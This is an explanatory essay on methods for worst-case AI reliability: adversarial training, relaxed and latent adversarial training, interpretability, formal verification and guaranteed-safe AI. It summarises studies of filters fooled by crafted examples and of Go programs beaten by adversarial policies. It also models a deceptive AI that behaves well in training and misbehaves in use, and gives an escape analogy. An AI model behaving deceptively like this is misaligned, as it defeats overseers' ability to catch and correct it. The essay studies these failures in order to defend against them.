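Tests and forecasts can estimate how often a system fails, but they cannot show that it will never fail. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described three approaches that might come closer to a guarantee:

- adversarial training, which finds inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them
- interpretability, which looks inside the model for signs of how it might fail
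- verification, which looks for a mathematical proof that no input makes the model behave badly.

The aim is a model that behaves acceptably on every input and still performs well on average. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger quotes Christiano's two conditions for defining "acceptable". People should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder.

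This standard allows honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful, but it might not allow deceiving people. It is less demanding than maximin because it only rules out the worst behaviour, while maximin requires making the lowest V as high as possible. In an unfamiliar situation, a model can often meet the standard by doing nothing.

Christiano was most concerned about malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something harmful, rather than failures caused by a lack of ability. The two can be hard to separate. If a system makes a small error in predicting people's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one with the highest predicted score, the error leads it to use its abilities to pursue the wrong outcome.

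### Why a penalty in training is not enough

Developers could simply penalise unacceptable behaviour during training. Hubinger uses a simple model to show how little this guarantees. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability p at every step, and developers notice every lapse during training. If all values of p seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n acceptable training steps the probability density of p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in m steps of real use is

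1 − ∫₀¹ (n + 1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = m/(n + m + 1).

Hubinger also considers a deceptive model that misbehaves at random, at the rate that gives it the best chance of passing training and misbehaving later. If the model behaves well with probability p on each input, that chance is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ) for n inputs in training and m afterwards. It is highest when pᵐ = n/(n + m).

| Steps in use per training step | Chance of a lapse in use, unknown rate | Chance of passing training and then lapsing, deceptive model |
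|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Training gives good protection only if it includes far more steps than real use will. This calculation also assumes that nothing distinguishes the situations in training from those in use, so it would not apply to a system that reaches new conditions under strong optimisation.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to find rare failures before they happen in use. It is a loop:

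1. Train a model on ordinary data.
2. Have an adversary, which may be a person or another model, search for inputs that make it behave unacceptably.
3. Check that each one is a real failure.
4. Train the model on these examples as well.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the adversary finds nothing more.

The loop can end because no failures remain or because the adversary isn't good enough to find them. Christiano gives an example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would find 24 failures. If a million copies of the system ran for a year and met new situations as quickly as the search did, they would encounter 44.

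*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on a deliberately simple task. A language model added one sentence to a short piece of fiction, and a second model, the filter, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled examples, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors wrote examples that fooled the filter, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then used special software to produce more.

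The final test used about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made failures harder to find but had no measurable effect on the failure rate in ordinary use. That rate was already low because the filter rejected any text it scored as more than about 0.2 per cent likely to contain an injury. Raters found that this strict cutoff hardly reduced the quality of the stories, but this may not be true of other tasks.

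About one in 37,000 of the test examples that the final filter accepted contained an injury. At that rate, about 27,000 of a billion accepted continuations would contain one. But this estimate is based on only two misses, so the true rate could plausibly be more than three times as high.

The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In a follow-up check with a cutoff of 50 per cent, the filter classed more than 99 per cent of a separate set of software-assisted examples as harmless, although most contained injuries. The team also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the contractors' style of example. It did not consider the result strong evidence against adversarial training, because a larger model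 and more frequent retraining might have worked better.

They also concluded that they had chosen the wrong kind of task. The filter could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the sentence. The catastrophes that worried them would take skill to cause, so a competent model could avoid them by not trying to cause them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

The board game Go is a better test of whether competence brings reliability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. They trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs.

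The opponent won by leading KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders, such as letting a large ring of its stones be captured. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games even when given time to search ten million positions per move. Human experts also learned the strategy and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is a proxy, U, for its real chance, V. The two agree closely in the positions that arise when strong players meet, but not in these unusual ones. An opponent deliberately creates these positions, so this is adversarial rather than extremal Goodhart. But it still shows that a proxy can be superhuman on average and badly wrong in conditions its training rarely covered.

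*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was extra training on positions from known attacks, which KataGo's developer had already begun. The second was nine rounds of the full adversarial training loop. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was at fault. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program.

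| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows come from different opponents, so they do not show the effect of search alone. For example, the opponent that won 81 per cent of games against the second defence won only about 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096 steps. The defences made attacks harder and required attackers to use more computation, but none of them stopped newly trained opponents. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring of stones, which people easily learn to handle.

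Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their training loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust, but nobody could tell from the loop alone that the collection was complete.

Go has exact rules, a known goal and a limited choice of moves, so a defence that fails there is unlikely to be enough in more open settings. However, the attackers could play as many games as they liked against a fixed copy of the program. A system that changed during use, or that few people could test, would be harder to exploit.

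The weakness may still exist. The former world champion Ke Jie remarked in a livestream that deliberately weak and disorderly play can beat the best Go programs, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), but this was not a controlled test. In normal play the programs remain far ahead of humans. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

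Cooperative games pose a further difficulty because an adversary rewarded for its partner's failure can sabotage the game, so the partner learns nothing useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids this by limiting the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. The resulting agents were more robust to the two kinds of attack tested, while ordinary adversarial training failed because the adversary sabotaged the game. Both attacks were restricted in the same way as the training adversary, so the results do not show how the agents would cope with other kinds of attack.

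### Searching descriptions and internal states

Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce in advance. Hubinger cites Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of a huge number that nobody has yet factored. An adversary that had to supply a complete input would never find the failure.

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed, lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. For any description A, such as "the input contains the factors of this number",

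P(unacceptable) ≥ P(A) · P(unacceptable, given A).

Hubinger suggests multiplying the probability that a described situation occurs in use by the probability that the model would misbehave in it, searching for the description with the largest product, and basing the model's penalty on that product. If a situation has a one in a million chance of occurring and the model would misbehave in it half the time, the penalty is based on a probability of one in two million. This gives more weight to likely situations and stops the adversary from succeeding with an absurdly specific description.

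Someone must still estimate both probabilities without seeing an example. Hubinger's proposal gives this job to a more capable version of the same model, with human involvement and tools for examining the model's internal workings. The estimates are trustworthy only if that overseer is itself acceptable. Developers might use an older version they already trust as the overseer, but the approach would still depend on it detecting every important kind of failure.

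Latent adversarial training makes the search easier in a different way, by letting the adversary change the model's internal activity directly instead of looking for an input that would cause the change. Suppose a model misbehaves when some internal quantity exceeds 5, and every input that testers can find keeps it below 3. An adversary that can add up to 3 will quickly expose the problem, and training can correct it. If the misbehaviour began at 7, the same adversary would miss it.

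Allowing larger changes to a model's internal states covers more hidden failures, but it also covers states that no real input produces. Training the model to behave well in those states may reduce its performance for no benefit. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed and latent methods as possible ways to find attacks with less computing. Neither method provides a guarantee unless the search covers every description or internal state that matters.

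Interpretability could help with such searches. Christiano argues that training develops capability only in the parts of a model that are used on training data. A malign failure requires capability, so it must rely on some of those parts. Researchers might therefore find it by studying how the model processes ordinary examples, without knowing what triggers it.

As an analogy, Christiano imagines aliens who breed people to solve mathematical problems. The people solve every test problem. If the aliens could read the people's thoughts, they might discover that the people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

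Interpretability tools can also miss failures, and using them repeatedly in training may make this worse. If developers keep removing the failures the tools reveal, the remaining ones may be those the tools cannot reveal. Christiano therefore advises developers who are unsure of their methods to treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### What formal verification proves

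Urban, in *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, notes that learned models offer only probabilistic guarantees, which cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate under all circumstances. Formal verification aims to prove a statement of this form:

For every input x in a set S, the output f(x) has property P.

A proof of such a statement is called a certificate. It covers every input in S, including those nobody has tested.

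Consider a tiny network with one input, x, between −1 and 1. It has two units, and each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs to get y. Suppose P requires y to stay below 1.5.

A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so this method shows only that y is at most 2, which isn't enough to prove P. An exact method splits the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second unit outputs zero, and when x is negative, the first unit does. In both cases y is at most 1, so P holds for every input in the range.

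Splitting can produce up to 2ᵏ cases for k units that can each be active or inactive, or about 10⁹⁰ cases for 300 units. Good methods rule out most cases without checking them one by one. In 2017, a method called Reluplex proved properties of 300-unit networks that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions. Exact checking of this kind is far from feasible for language models with billions of parameters.

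The quick method needs about as much computing as running the network twice, so it can handle much larger networks. But its ranges usually widen at each layer until they are too wide to prove anything useful. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, though it may then perform less well.

The choice of S also limits how useful a certificate is. For an image classifier, S might contain every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph, in which case the certificate gives no information about other photographs. Extremal Goodhart concerns inputs far from those people have examined, so a useful certificate would need a very broad S. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

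Even if the calculation were possible, someone would have to define P. Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of human judgement as the definition, and proving that a faster model never does anything the slow one would reject. A reader objected that verification would need to consult the slow model far more often than training does, especially in a complex environment. Christiano replied that it might not need many more consultations if the property were easy to satisfy. For example, a randomly initialised model would almost never cause a catastrophe that requires skill. They therefore disagree partly about whether catastrophes are simple enough to rule out without understanding everything else the model does.

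### Guaranteed safe AI

Verifying a network's outputs is not enough if harm depends on what those outputs do in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what the system must or must not bring about
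- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model can leave out details that do not affect the specification. Where possible, it should be conservative, allowing for more than can actually happen. If the model includes everything that can happen in reality and the specification holds throughout the model, the specification also holds in reality.

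Take a warehouse robot that must never be moving within 1 metre of a person. It travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. If the world model assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 1.5 metres while the robot stops, so it must begin braking when someone is 2.5 metres away. The safety guarantee fails if somebody runs towards it at 5 metres per second. A model that allowed for 13 metres per second, faster than any human sprinter, would be safe, but the robot would have to brake whenever anyone was within 8 metres, so it might never get anything done in a busy warehouse.

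A short calculation separates what the verifier proves from what people must assume. Let p be the highest probability of breaking the specification according to the proof, and δ the most by which the world model could understate that probability. Let g be the probability of serious harm that the specification does not forbid. Then

P(serious harm) ≤ p + δ + g.

If p is one in a billion, δ is one in 10,000 and g is one in 1,000, the limit is about one in 900. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change this limit.

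The value of δ is hard to know. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish safety. Errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can make those errors persist. A small average error would also give little protection against a system that searched for plans, because the plans with the highest predicted scores may be those where the world model is most wrong.

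One response is to learn world models that people can check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should build a model suitable for formal analysis as it learns, and detect and correct departures from its specification while it operates. It cites research in which agents learned world models with measurable error. This approach could reduce δ in familiar conditions, but not necessarily elsewhere.

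### Does cheaper proof solve the problem?

Recent results have considerably weakened the traditional objection that formal proof takes too much labour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete proof of that theorem in which a computer checked every step. The proof took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines in the programming language Lean.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a team of 1,000 AI agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. The agents' proof was one-seventh as long. People do not have to trust the agents that write such a proof, because the computer would reject an invalid step. In principle, a developer could use the same approach to get safety proofs from an untrusted AI system.

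However, the agents received a precise task. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 results from the earlier project. Mathematicians had known for three decades that the theorem was true. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by a mathematician who had been working on a computer-checked proof, notes that the September version followed a 1995 account of the argument. Nobody has a comparable argument that a large AI model is safe, and any particular model may be unsafe.

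Anthropic relied on isolation and monitoring, rather than a proof, to keep the 1,000 agents safe. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

Making proofs easier to produce reduces p in the formula above, and it may allow developers to use more detailed world models. It doesn't reduce g, because a computer can check whether a proof matches a specification but not whether the specification, which is still a proxy, captures what people want. The warehouse robot could park across a fire exit without breaking its rule, and a system that optimised hard would have a reason to do so if that saved time. In Yudkowsky's cauldron example, a verifier could have correctly certified that the agent itself moved no more than 50 kilograms, even while agents it had built flooded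 the workplace.
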